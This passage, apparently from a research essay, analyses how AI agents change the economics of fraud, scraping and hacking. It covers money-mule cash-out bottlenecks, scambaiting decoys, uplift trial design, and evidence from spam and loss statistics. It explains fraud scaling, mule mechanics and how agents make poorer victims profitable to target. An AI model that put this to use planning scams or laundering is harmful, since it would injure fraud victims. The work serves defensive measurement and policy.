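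There are some signs that scammers are competing for a limited pool of victims. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users speculate that the growth of fraud was using up new victims. Some people in the romance-scam trade recommended fewer, more personal interactions at higher prices. Paid adult-content sites were also drawing customers away, so the forum evidence can't show how much of the pressure came from other scammers.

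Crowding doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attempts. Phishers may carry on at a loss because they hope for a lucky break or believe exaggerated stories about easy money. Experienced phishers can then earn more by selling tools to newcomers than by phishing. A surge in agent-written scam messages could therefore mean that most senders are doing badly, though recipients still have to deal with the messages.

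### From bottlenecks to saturation

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues combine several of these limits in *Silicon den*, which treats cybercrime as a kind of start-up. Hughes and colleagues summarise its model in six stages. A new crime needs certain preconditions, and then the people behind it must overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. They look for ways to scale up, run into bottlenecks, and depend on defenders being absent or ineffective. Competition for victims and other resources then leads to saturation, which sets a hard limit on growth.

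In this model, agents mainly lower barriers to entry and give attackers ways to scale up. The later limits remain, and attackers who grow faster may reach them sooner. The model is better as a checklist than as a forecast because almost any outcome fits one of its stages. Its predictions can be tested only if somebody names the bottleneck in advance, and for fraud the main candidate is cash-out.

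### Cash-out as the bottleneck

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains why stealing a bank password is easier than stealing the money. American banks must refund customers for most unauthorised transfers, and can reverse a transfer while the money is still in the American banking system. Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that banks can't reverse, often without knowing they are helping a criminal.

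In one example, a thief sends $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank takes back the $100. The victim has lost nothing, the mule has lost $90, and the thief still has $90. If the mule can't pay, the mule's bank bears the loss. That bank therefore has to judge how much it can safely let an account holder send, much as it would judge a loan.

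The number of completed thefts is the smaller of N·p, the number of successful attempts, and M·q, the number of payments the receiving accounts can take. M is the number of accounts, and q is the number of payments each can take before a bank closes it. Suppose a gang holds 1,000 conversations a month by hand, 1% of them succeed, and it has six accounts that can each take five payments. It completes 10 thefts. If agents raise the number of conversations to 10,000, 100 people are willing to pay, but the accounts can take only 30 payments, so a tenfold increase in attempts only triples thefts. Even cheaper conversations would not increase thefts further unless the gang got more accounts. Doubling the number of accounts would double thefts to 60.

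Florêncio and Herley's main evidence that money mules are scarce is that stolen logins sold for about 5% of the money in the accounts. They argue that nobody would sell a login so cheaply if emptying an account were easy. But the low price could have other causes. In an earlier paper, they blamed it on dishonest sellers, who made buyers unwilling to pay much for anything.

In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which makes it easy to send money to strangers. The four largest American investment firms held far more money but drew less than 1% of the attacks. This fits the idea that attackers choose targets where they can get money out.

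*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) makes a similar argument about ride-hailing and payment platforms. He and Loh work at Grab, a Southeast Asian company that offers both. According to their "Fraudster's Trilemma", an organised group can't have large scale, low cost and many separate cash-out points at once. The cost per fake account falls as the group grows, because it spreads the cost of software and devices over more accounts. But each merchant account, bank card or mule needs its own identity check or recruitment, so the cost per cash-out point doesn't fall and may rise with demand. Attackers therefore use a few cash-out points for many fake accounts.

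The two cases show this pattern. In the first, people used fake accounts and discount codes to pay for sham trips with colluding drivers. On one day, 84 drivers were linked to 3,322 of the 3,337 accounts that reviewers had confirmed as fraudulent, or about 40 accounts each. In the second, fraudsters used stolen cards to top up accounts and spent the money with colluding merchants. Police had listed 81 people whose devices also showed signs of tampering, and all 81 were linked to the same seven merchants. Both cases come from one company, and a group that cashed out through more drivers or merchants might have escaped notice.

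**Cash-out costs and small thefts.** The cost of accounts to receive stolen money matters most when each payment is small. In the first table of this section, agents made a $35,000 profit from 500 victims who lost $100 each. If a receiving account costs $150 (one asking price from the website where AI agents hire people) and handles five payments, the attacker needs 100 accounts for $15,000, and profit falls to $20,000. If banks close each account after two payments, the accounts cost $37,500 and the scheme loses money. Even with that limit, the 10 victims with $2,000 each would require only five accounts, costing $750. Expensive accounts therefore mainly protect poorer people, whom agents would otherwise make profitable to target.

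If the fee were instead a percentage, such as 40% (an invented rate), the attacker would keep $60 of each $100 and still make $15,000 from the poorer group, before paying for accounts. How much the cash-out step protects people therefore depends on how launderers charge and on current prices. The 10% commission in the mule example is only illustrative, the 5% price for logins is more than 15 years old, and He and Loh don't put a price on a cash-out point.

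The limit is probably looser for some scams. He and Loh expect their trilemma to weaken where attackers can use cryptocurrency exchanges with lax controls or automate the resale of digital goods. This matters for romance-baiting, in which victims buy cryptocurrency themselves. Refund rules also matter, because banks often treat a payment as authorised when a scammer persuades the victim to send it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. If few payments are reversed, each receiving account may last longer and the mule may lose nothing.

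Agents could also reduce the cost of cash-out. Criminals recruit many unwitting mules through job offers and romance scams, which involve the kind of conversation agents now handle cheaply. An agent might recruit more mules, but it couldn't make banks trust them with larger transfers. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no forum market for AI tools that automate cashing out.

This limit mostly doesn't apply to scraping, because a company that copies pages for its own use has no money to launder. When costs fall, how much more it copies depends on how much data it wants and how well websites block it.

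### How defenders could respond

Defenders can target the bottleneck with scambaiting agents, which are AI decoys that find out which accounts receive the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models a scammer who must guess from the conversation whether a target is real. When 30% of targets are decoys, the scammer gains 53 points from the average real victim and loses 32 on the average decoy. In the model, scamming becomes unprofitable when decoys make up 55–60% of targets.

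Cheaper conversations would raise that threshold. If the scammer's behaviour stays the same, the break-even share of decoys is the gain per victim divided by that gain plus the loss per decoy. The figures above give 62%, close to the model's result. If the loss per decoy fell to an eighth of its current value, the share would be 93%, which defenders are unlikely to reach.

Exposing accounts may work better. In the model's longer campaigns, the scammer starts with 50 mule accounts, loses one whenever a decoy obtains its details, and can't replace it. The researchers then made scammers more efficient in several ways:

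- Contacting people eight times as fast used up the accounts in about two hours instead of 16, after roughly the same number of conversations.
- Cutting the cost of each conversational turn to an eighth raised the gain per conversation from 29 to 40 points. But scammers stayed in conversations longer and gave away account details to a larger share of the decoys, so the 50 accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758, and the total gain barely changed.
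- Spreading the same number of decoys over eight times as many targets raised the total gain about sevenfold.

Agents mainly help scammers reach more people, so defenders would have to add decoys as fast as scammers add targets. Every campaign ended when the accounts ran out, which the researchers attribute to their assumptions about the size of each pool. If scammers can buy new accounts, exposing one raises their costs but doesn't stop them.

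Detection can also focus on cash-out. He and Loh started with a weak warning sign, the use of a discount code, which on its own would have flagged more than 20,000 users in a day, only 16% of them confirmed fraudsters. They then looked for drivers whose passengers used codes unusually often. This led to 59 drivers and 3,196 users, of whom 94% were confirmed fraudsters, so staff had 59 cases to review instead of 20,000. The company began using the method in December 2025, and the abuse never returned to its earlier peak. But staff had already suspended some promotions and were running other checks, so the decline can't be attributed to the method alone.

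Looking at cash-out points partly avoids the problem that AI makes fake accounts look less repetitive. The group in the first case would have needed about 830 drivers instead of 84 to cut the number of fake accounts per driver from 40 to four. Attackers can also hide by mixing genuine customers into the same cash-out points or by avoiding the particular warning sign, though He and Loh argue that this costs money too.

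### Telling a cash-out limit from a labour limit

The two limits should produce different evidence as agents spread.

| Observation | If cash-out sets the limit | If labour sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering fees and account prices | Rise, as more stolen money competes for the same accounts | Stay about the same while thefts increase |
| Stolen logins and willing victims that attackers can't turn into money | Increase | Stay rare |
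| Banks close many receiving accounts at once | Completed thefts fall until attackers replace the accounts | Little change, because attackers have spare accounts |
| Police close a large scam centre but its launderers keep working | Other gangs use the free accounts, and total thefts soon recover | Total thefts fall until gangs replace the workers |
| Scams with easy cash-out, compared with similar scams that need mules | Grow much faster | Grow at similar rates |

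Rising laundering fees could come from extra demand by agent-run scams or from a crackdown by banks. The amount of money laundered helps to distinguish the two, because it should fall in a crackdown but hold steady or grow if demand has increased.

The factor that limits a scam can also change. The gang with six accounts was short of labour before it had agents and short of accounts afterwards, and its thefts tripled in between. Evidence that cash-out limits a scam today therefore wouldn't show how much agents had increased thefts before the scam reached that limit.

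## Controlled experiments that would measure uplift

A small-scale experiment can compare results with and without AI agents, which is useful because nobody can rerun a real scam operation without its agents to see how much less it would have stolen. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that with enough people the groups differ on average only in the tools they receive. If one group does better, the tools are the likely cause.

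### People standing in for attackers

A trial of commodity abuse would recruit people of known skill and randomly give each of them ordinary tools alone, ordinary tools plus a chatbot, or ordinary tools plus an agent. The ordinary tools should match what an offender could already buy, using lawful equivalents of a rented kit such as ready-made pages, message templates, translation software and someone to ask for help.

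Participants would then attempt a lawful replica of the abuse. For fraud, they might try to persuade volunteers who had agreed to be approached to hand over an invented code or part of a small sum that the researchers had given them. For account abuse and scraping, they could work on test websites that the researchers had built and defended. Randomising separately within each skill level would stop one group from getting most of the programmers by chance, and would show whether beginners or experts gained more.

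The researchers would record successes, hours worked, money spent and time spent supervising the AI. The table uses invented results from a trial in which each group makes 2,000 attempts.

| Group | Successes | Hours worked | Hours spent supervising AI | Spent on tools | Cost per success at $3 an hour | Same, at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 60 | 400 | 0 | $300 | $25 | $138 |
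| With a chatbot | 80 | 400 | 60 | $400 | $20 | $105 |
| With an agent | 60 | 100 | 80 | $1,500 | $30 | $58 |

The agent cuts the cost per success by more than half for an attacker who pays $20 an hour, and raises it for one who pays $3. If the researchers had counted only successes, they would have seen no difference from using the agent. The chatbot group has 20 more successes than the ordinary group, but a gap that size could be due to chance. Participants might also be careless with the researchers' money. Letting each person keep whatever they don't spend from a fixed budget would encourage them to economise, as a real attacker would.

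### What trials of novices have found

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how language models affect people's performance. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven examined misuse by attackers. No published trial seems to have asked novices to run a replica fraud with and without AI. In the phishing and romance-scam experiments described earlier, researchers built and ran the AI themselves, so the results don't show whether a beginner could have done the same. The closest precedents come from biology and hacking.

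In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, tasks that together model how to produce a virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked.

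Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, and the difference was not significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would favour the AI group by at least that much about 6% of the time. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

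With nine completions in total, the trial could not rule out that AI made a difference. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than they had expected from their advisers and pilot tests.

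*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a second biology study, found a large effect. Novices worked on computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose three- to fourfold. The effect is too large to dismiss, although only ten people did the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI.

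*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 and divided 157 people of different skill levels into groups with and without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, which are linked hacking tasks on practice systems. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them start more than it helped them finish.

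Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the trial was small. If 20% of novices could finish the easiest chain without AI (an invented figure), reliably detecting an 18-point rise would take about 96 novices in each group, which is more people than the whole trial had across all skill levels.

Hacking contests attract more people but are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes one in which 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The organisers did not assign teams to AI at random, so the teams that entered with agents may already have been better.

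### Why the results differ between fields

Physical skill is part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues' participants had to handle cells and equipment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues' participants only had to produce answers, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Measured uplift also depends on the control group's resources. On one of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets, the researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the method. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, although an omitted instruction and some model refusals also affected that test. Giving participants a rented kit might have the same effect in a fraud experiment.

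*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that novices tended to write poor AI prompts and repeat them, hoping for a better answer, while experts gave more technical detail. But some people with little or no experience used AI to learn what they needed and solved challenges they could not have solved without it.

An agent needs much less from its user than a chatbot does. After the RAND trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain instructions that drew on no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people with chatbots spent up to eight hours on the same challenges and almost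 never solved the harder ones.

The agent's result alone would only demonstrate capability, but the researchers had already measured people on the same tasks, so they could also compare the agent with people using 2025 chatbots. The result doesn't show what a novice could do with bought hacking tools, and the practice systems had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

Some tasks in commodity abuse, such as writing messages and filling in forms, resemble the computer tasks on which AI helped most, so a fraud trial with current agents might well find a larger effect than the chatbot trials did. Others, such as getting past an identity check or withdrawing stolen money, are more like the laboratory work because good advice isn't enough to complete them.

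### Plotting success against money spent

A trial that gives every group the same budget measures each method's success rate only at that budget. A more informative test varies the budget and plots successes against money spent. The next table gives example results for an invented scheme. The script is cheap but soon runs out of people who will respond to it. A person costs $50 per success. The agent costs $200 to set up, then $25 per success.

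| Total spending | Successes with a script | Successes with a person | Successes with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $200 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| $400 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| $1,000 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| $5,000 | 7 | 100 | 192 |

The curves for the person and the agent cross at $400. An attacker with less than that does better by hiring a person or using the script, and one with more does better with the agent. A test at $1,000 alone would give 32 successes for the agent and 20 for the person, which is correct but would mislead anyone interested in small operators.

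Cheaper models would also lower the crossing point. If the agent's cost per success fell from $25 to $2, the curves would cross at about $208 instead of $400. They could not cross below $200, however cheap the model became, because the attacker must pay for the set-up first.

Researchers have drawn such curves for hacking agents. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models 39 hacking puzzles, three times each, with a spending limit on every try. With a limit of 80 cents, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, solved 76% of its 117 tries, at an average of 34 cents per success. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86%. The 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 each, so an attacker with plenty of targets would do better to give up early and move on to the next one. (The paper's own figures for cost per solved puzzle are three times as high, because they divide the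 cost of all three tries by the number solved in one.)

A larger budget helps some models more than others. Raising the limit from 80 cents to $2.10 increased Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 19 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by less than three. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on longer attacks kept rising with the computing budget. Increasing that budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no more skill from the operator.

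Neither set of curves includes a person or a script, so neither shows where an attacker should switch. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) comes closer by comparing an agent's cost with human pay. It reports that one agent cost $18.21 an hour, while the average American penetration tester, who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses, earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. A second version of the agent found a similar number of weaknesses but cost $59 an hour, which would remove almost all of the saving. The saving also depends on the wage. If a scam-centre worker costs $3 an hour, an agent at $18.21 would have to do about six times as much work per hour to break even.

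### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. If the success rate is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a gap like the one in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (18% against 46%) with two separate groups would take about 40 people in each. The number per group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², where 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. Here the sum in brackets is 0.396 and the squared difference is 0.078.

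*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81. The table gives both.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Needed per group, 5% level | Needed per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 46% | 40 | 68 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 | 540 |
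| 2% | 3% | 3,800 | 6,500 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 | 66,000 |

The second row starts from the completion rate in Hong and colleagues' control group. Their trial would have needed roughly four times as many people to reliably detect a doubling of that rate.

The success rates in the third row are closer to those of mass scams. A rise from 2% to 3% would give an attacker 50% more victims, but a trial would need 7,600 targets to detect it, with 3,800 in each group. Researchers would expect about 76 successes in one group and 114 in the other. The largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had nearly 5,000 participants.

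These are numbers of targets, and one participant playing an attacker can contact many of them. That makes a large trial more practical, but a persuasive participant will succeed more often with everyone, so 100 attempts by one person give researchers less information than 100 attempts by different people. If each participant makes m attempts and ρ measures how alike one participant's results are, the number of attempts needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 attempts each and a ρ of only 0.01 (an invented value), the factor is 1.99, and each group would need about 7,600 attempts by 76 people.

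Measuring an earlier step, such as a reply, would take fewer targets because replies are more common than payments. However, AI might bring in more replies from people who never pay. Measuring hours of labour avoids this problem. If the average hours in two groups differ by one standard deviation (the usual variation from person to person), about 17 people per group are enough to detect the difference. A modest trial could therefore show that agents save labour long before any trial could show that they raise the success rate of a mass scam.

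*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) places less weight on statistical power and argues for closely observing how different people work with AI, to understand how uplift happens. Observation can explain why a beginner gets stuck, which a success rate can't. But it won't show whether an attacker's cost per success has fallen from $25 to $20, so a trial of commodity abuse needs both close observation and statistical power.

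### What better design can repair

Agreeing to receive a fake scam may make people unusually suspicious, or unusually relaxed because they know nothing bad will happen. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking volunteers to accept simulated scams at some point over several months without saying when or in what form, and can explain everything afterwards. Any remaining effect should raise or lower the success rates of every group, so the ratio between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. The ratio could still be wrong if volunteers who expect an experiment about AI look harder for signs of AI.

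Simulated targets avoid the consent problem but may not behave like people. In the marketplace test, Squire had two people check the program's labelling of the outcomes, which makes the count of payments trustworthy but doesn't show that the model-played buyers behaved like real ones. Simulated targets are still useful for pilot tests that find faults in the task before researchers pay for human volunteers.

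Students may not represent criminals, so researchers could recruit people whose lawful work is similar to that of criminals, such as telephone sales or web programming, and test their skills rather than rely on self-ratings. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a truly representative sample as probably impossible and recommends recording as much as possible about the participants.

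An attacker's motivation is harder to reproduce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends paying participants so that their motivation is similar to an attacker's. It also warns that bonuses give the control group a reason to use AI secretly. Hong and colleagues limited this by supplying the devices and blocking AI on them, and only four of the 76 people in their control group reported using it. A trial lasting a few days still can't reproduce the persistence of an offender who keeps trying for a year.

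**Safeguards affect the result.** Half of the RAND participants who had AI had requests refused, whereas Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% of Kassianik and colleagues' puzzles before OpenAI verified their account and 87% afterwards, although other things may have changed between the two runs. Criminals might not pass that verification, so a trial can test both an open-weight model and a commercial model on an ordinary account.

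**Models change before publication.** RAND published its trial in May 2026, four months after it ended, and released a follow-up with newer agents less than a month later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. Hong and colleagues instead added GPT-5 to their trial on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

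Fixing the version makes the result clearer, but the result still goes out of date. Researchers can partly solve this by keeping the tasks and the control group's results, and rerunning only the agent whenever a new model appears. They would have to reset the test systems before each run, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one agent use progress left behind by an earlier one. Rerunning costs little for an agent that works almost alone, but a chatbot trial needs new participants, and the control group's tools go out of date as sellers build AI into ordinary phishing kits.

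**No ethics board would allow real fraud.** Researchers can bring a replica closer to real conditions by charging participants market prices for accounts and closing those accounts as often as platforms do. They could also limit the number of accounts that receive the money, but that limit would largely determine the result. In the profit equation, a good trial can measure c, the cost per attempt, and compare p, the success rate, between methods. It can't measure v, the money an attacker keeps, because nobody in the trial loses savings, launders money or risks arrest.

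## Field measurements that would show uplift in real crime

Crime figures cover real financial losses, which no trial can reproduce. But criminals aren't randomly assigned AI agents, so a rise in fraud could have many causes besides AI. To use this data, a researcher has to work out how uplift would change the figures, what else would change them in the same way, and what further observation would distinguish the two.

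### Pay, prices and job adverts

If agents replace people who type scam messages, those people's pay should fall, while prices for whatever agents can't supply should hold steady or rise. But a fall in pay isn't enough by itself to show that agents are replacing workers. Suppose scam centres cut a chat worker's pay from $750 to $600 a month (the second figure is invented). If they are also hiring fewer people, they need less of this labour, as they would if agents were doing it. If they are hiring more, recruiters and traffickers have probably found more workers.

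Comparing two prices rules out some explanations other than AI. If a worker costs $750 a month and a bank account for receiving stolen money costs $150, a month's pay buys five accounts. If pay falls to $600 and the account rises to $180, it buys 3.3. A change in the value of the local currency would move both prices together and leave the ratio near five. A crackdown by banks would still lower the ratio by making accounts more expensive, but it wouldn't explain a fall in pay.

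Job adverts could give a sharper test. Machine translation should shrink the extra pay that scam centres offer for fluent English, but people who appear on live video calls should keep their pay until software can replace them convincingly. Anthropic described a network of fake dating apps in September 2026 whose operators paid gig workers for each message, video call and social media follow, while Claude ran most of the personas. The operators were therefore still paying people for video calls in April 2026, though Anthropic doesn't report the rate.

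So far the evidence consists of single pay figures, such as the $750 salary in Malaysia, the $1,200 one in Laos and the forum user's offer of $120 an hour for help with AI models. They come from different places and different jobs, so they can't show a trend. The Cambridge index of phone-verification prices, which has daily figures, is a good model for the pay data researchers would need to collect.

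### The AI share of malicious messages

To measure how much spam AI writes, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda trained software to recognise AI-written text and ran it on unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (Hao, Tran and colleagues, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, 2025). According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they checked the software by assuming that people wrote nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counting any of those it flagged as AI-written as false alarms.

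If the software flags a share q of recent emails, raises false alarms on a share f of human ones and catches a share d of AI-written ones, then

AI share = (q − f)/(d − f)

With invented figures of 50% for q, 2% for f and 90% for d, the AI share is 55%. If software misses some AI text and rarely raises false alarms, the share it flags is therefore a minimum estimate of the AI share. The weak point is the assumption that human writing has stayed the same since 2022, because people who read a lot of chatbot text may start to write like it.

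Columbia University estimates that in April 2025 AI wrote at least about 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. If criminals used AI mainly to save labour, the second figure should be higher, because these emails take more work per target. Perhaps they are too short for AI to save much time, or too short for detection software to recognise AI's writing.

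The timing of adoption doesn't suggest that AI gives spammers a decisive advantage either. *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* (Greenberg) reports that the AI-generated share of spam rose steadily after ChatGPT's release, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since that July. If AI-written spam earned much more, the remaining spammers would have had a strong reason to switch. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports the lead researcher's view that attackers were using AI to improve their emails rather than to change their strategy.

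The AI share measures adoption, not uplift. To show uplift, a researcher would need to compare AI-written and human-written emails from the same senders and find that a larger share of the AI-written ones passed filters, drew replies or led to payments. An email provider could compare how many passed filters using records it already holds.

A change in what criminals send would be more informative than a change in whether a person or AI writes it. Attackers who exploit AI well should be sending more personalised phishing, because AI has made it so much easier to write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* drew 6,000 real phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and classed 3,937 of them as spear phishing. Only 8.6% of those were personalised, compared with 75–92% of the emails that language models wrote for the study. The archive may miss the most convincing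 emails, because recipients are less likely to recognise and report them, but repeating the measurement every year would show whether the gap is closing.

### What AI developers can see

An AI company can read what banned users asked its models to do, so it can sometimes count the people a scam reached. The dating-app network's 2.36 million messages in two weeks average no more than about 94 for each of the 25,000 people it reached. It reached about five people for each of its 4,700 personas.

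Anthropic doesn't give the number of operators, so the number of people contacted per operator is unknown. The feed that users swiped through had roughly three AI personas for each real gig worker, which implies about 1,600 workers, or 16 people contacted per worker. If 30 staff ran the apps (an invented figure), each would have reached about 830 people in two weeks.

Even that would be a poor measure of uplift. Koorimannil, the trafficked scam-centre worker, targeted about 50,000 people in a month, so in two weeks he alone reached about as many as the whole network. The difference is how much conversation each target got. At 20 seconds a message, a person would need about 31 minutes to send 94 messages, but Koorimannil had 22 seconds per target. Minutes of conversation per hour of the operators' own work would measure the gain much better, and agents should raise that figure sharply.

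When a real worker was available, a smaller AI model suggested three replies, the worker tapped one, and that reply took precedence over Claude's. The operators paid workers for this, so they presumably thought a real person improved the conversation enough to be worth the money. The case study doesn't report the operation's revenue, so we can't tell whether they were right.

Anthropic defines uplift in these reports as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is close to the definition used here. But its investigators can observe only what people did with Claude, and they have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI.

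Trends across such reports are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic (2025), the comparable case was a Telegram bot that wrote romance messages for other scammers to send. A year later the personas held the conversations themselves, which suggests that scammers are handing over more of the work. But these are selected cases and may not be representative. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month, a rate that depends on how many investigators the company employs. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes two more OpenAI cases, a fake dating service that pressed its targets for large payments and fake law firms that approached people who had already lost money to fraud. These cases confirm that scammers use the models in several kinds of fraud, but they don't show whether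 scammers earn more as a result.

Developers could make their figures far more useful by publishing how many accounts they ban for fraud each month under an unchanged detection method, and how many accounts they checked in total.

### Decoys

Decoys can be websites and accounts as well as chat personas. None has a real user behind it, so nearly every contact comes from an attacker or an automated program. Researchers can estimate how many visitors to a decoy website are agents by asking them reading questions like those in Xu and Li's test. A visitor who answers correctly, but faster than a person could read the text, is probably an agent.

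Here too, counting agents measures adoption rather than uplift. Decoy targets could test for uplift more directly. Scam-centre workers drop targets who seem poor because their time is worth more elsewhere, but scammers using an agent that costs 30 cents have less reason to. Researchers could therefore run matched decoys, some apparently wealthy and some not, and record how long scammers keep talking to each.

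Suppose scammers now pursue 10% of the poor decoys for more than a week, and a year later they pursue 30%. By the standard sample-size formula for trials, about 60 poor decoys in each year would be enough to detect that change reliably. The wealthy decoys are the control, because an equal rise in persistence with them would mean there was more scamming overall or fewer good targets. *Send to which account?* might provide a rough baseline from the human scammers in its 2,638 conversations, although its decoys were trying to obtain account details and may have kept conversations going longer than an ordinary target would.

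### Official figures on losses

In 2025, people sent 3 million fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to FTC testimony to Congress. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) puts the increase in losses at 27%, which fits the FTC figure of $12.5 billion for 2024. The FTC describes the increase as about 25%.

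Fraud losses were growing quickly before AI could have played much part. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports a rise of nearly 430% since 2020, which puts that year's losses at about $3 billion. Losses reached about $10 billion by 2023, growing about 49% a year over a period mostly before language models were in common use. Over the next two years, they grew about 26% a year. The totals show no acceleration, though growth might have slowed even more without AI.

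The size of each loss is a better clue, because cheap conversations should bring in many victims with little money. The figures point in different directions:

- From 2023 to 2024, the number of reports stayed about the same, but the share of people who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. About 41% more people lost money while total losses rose 25%, so the average victim lost about 11% less. This is what cheaper attempts would produce.
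- From 2024 to 2025, reports rose by about 15% and the average loss per report rose by about 10%. Lois Greisman of the FTC attributes the long-term growth largely to people losing $100,000 or more.

Large losses could still be due to AI, if agents do more of the work of gaining victims' trust in investment scams. They could equally be due to criminals getting better at moving cryptocurrency.

Changes in reporting could account for all of the growth in reported losses, from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. If actual losses were that high in both years, an increase in the share reported from 6.4% to 8.1% would produce the same growth. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the agency also collects reports from nearly 180 other sources, so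 a new contributor can raise the total.

Surveys avoid this problem by asking a sample of people whether they were victims. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) found that cybercrime as a whole fell from 2024 to 2025 while fraud and scams rose, and that the average loss did not change for any type of cybercrime. Cyber Daily's *Nearly half of Australians experienced cyber crime in 2025* (2026) gives the sample as 10,593 computer users. Conversational agents would cause roughly this pattern, with scams rising while other cybercrime falls. But respondents' use of important safety measures also fell for the second year running.

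### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It labels 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%). The label means only that a complaint refers to AI. It would cover a scam that used a cloned voice, but it could also cover a fake investment in an AI company or a victim who asked a chatbot for advice. The FBI didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the data can't show a trend yet.

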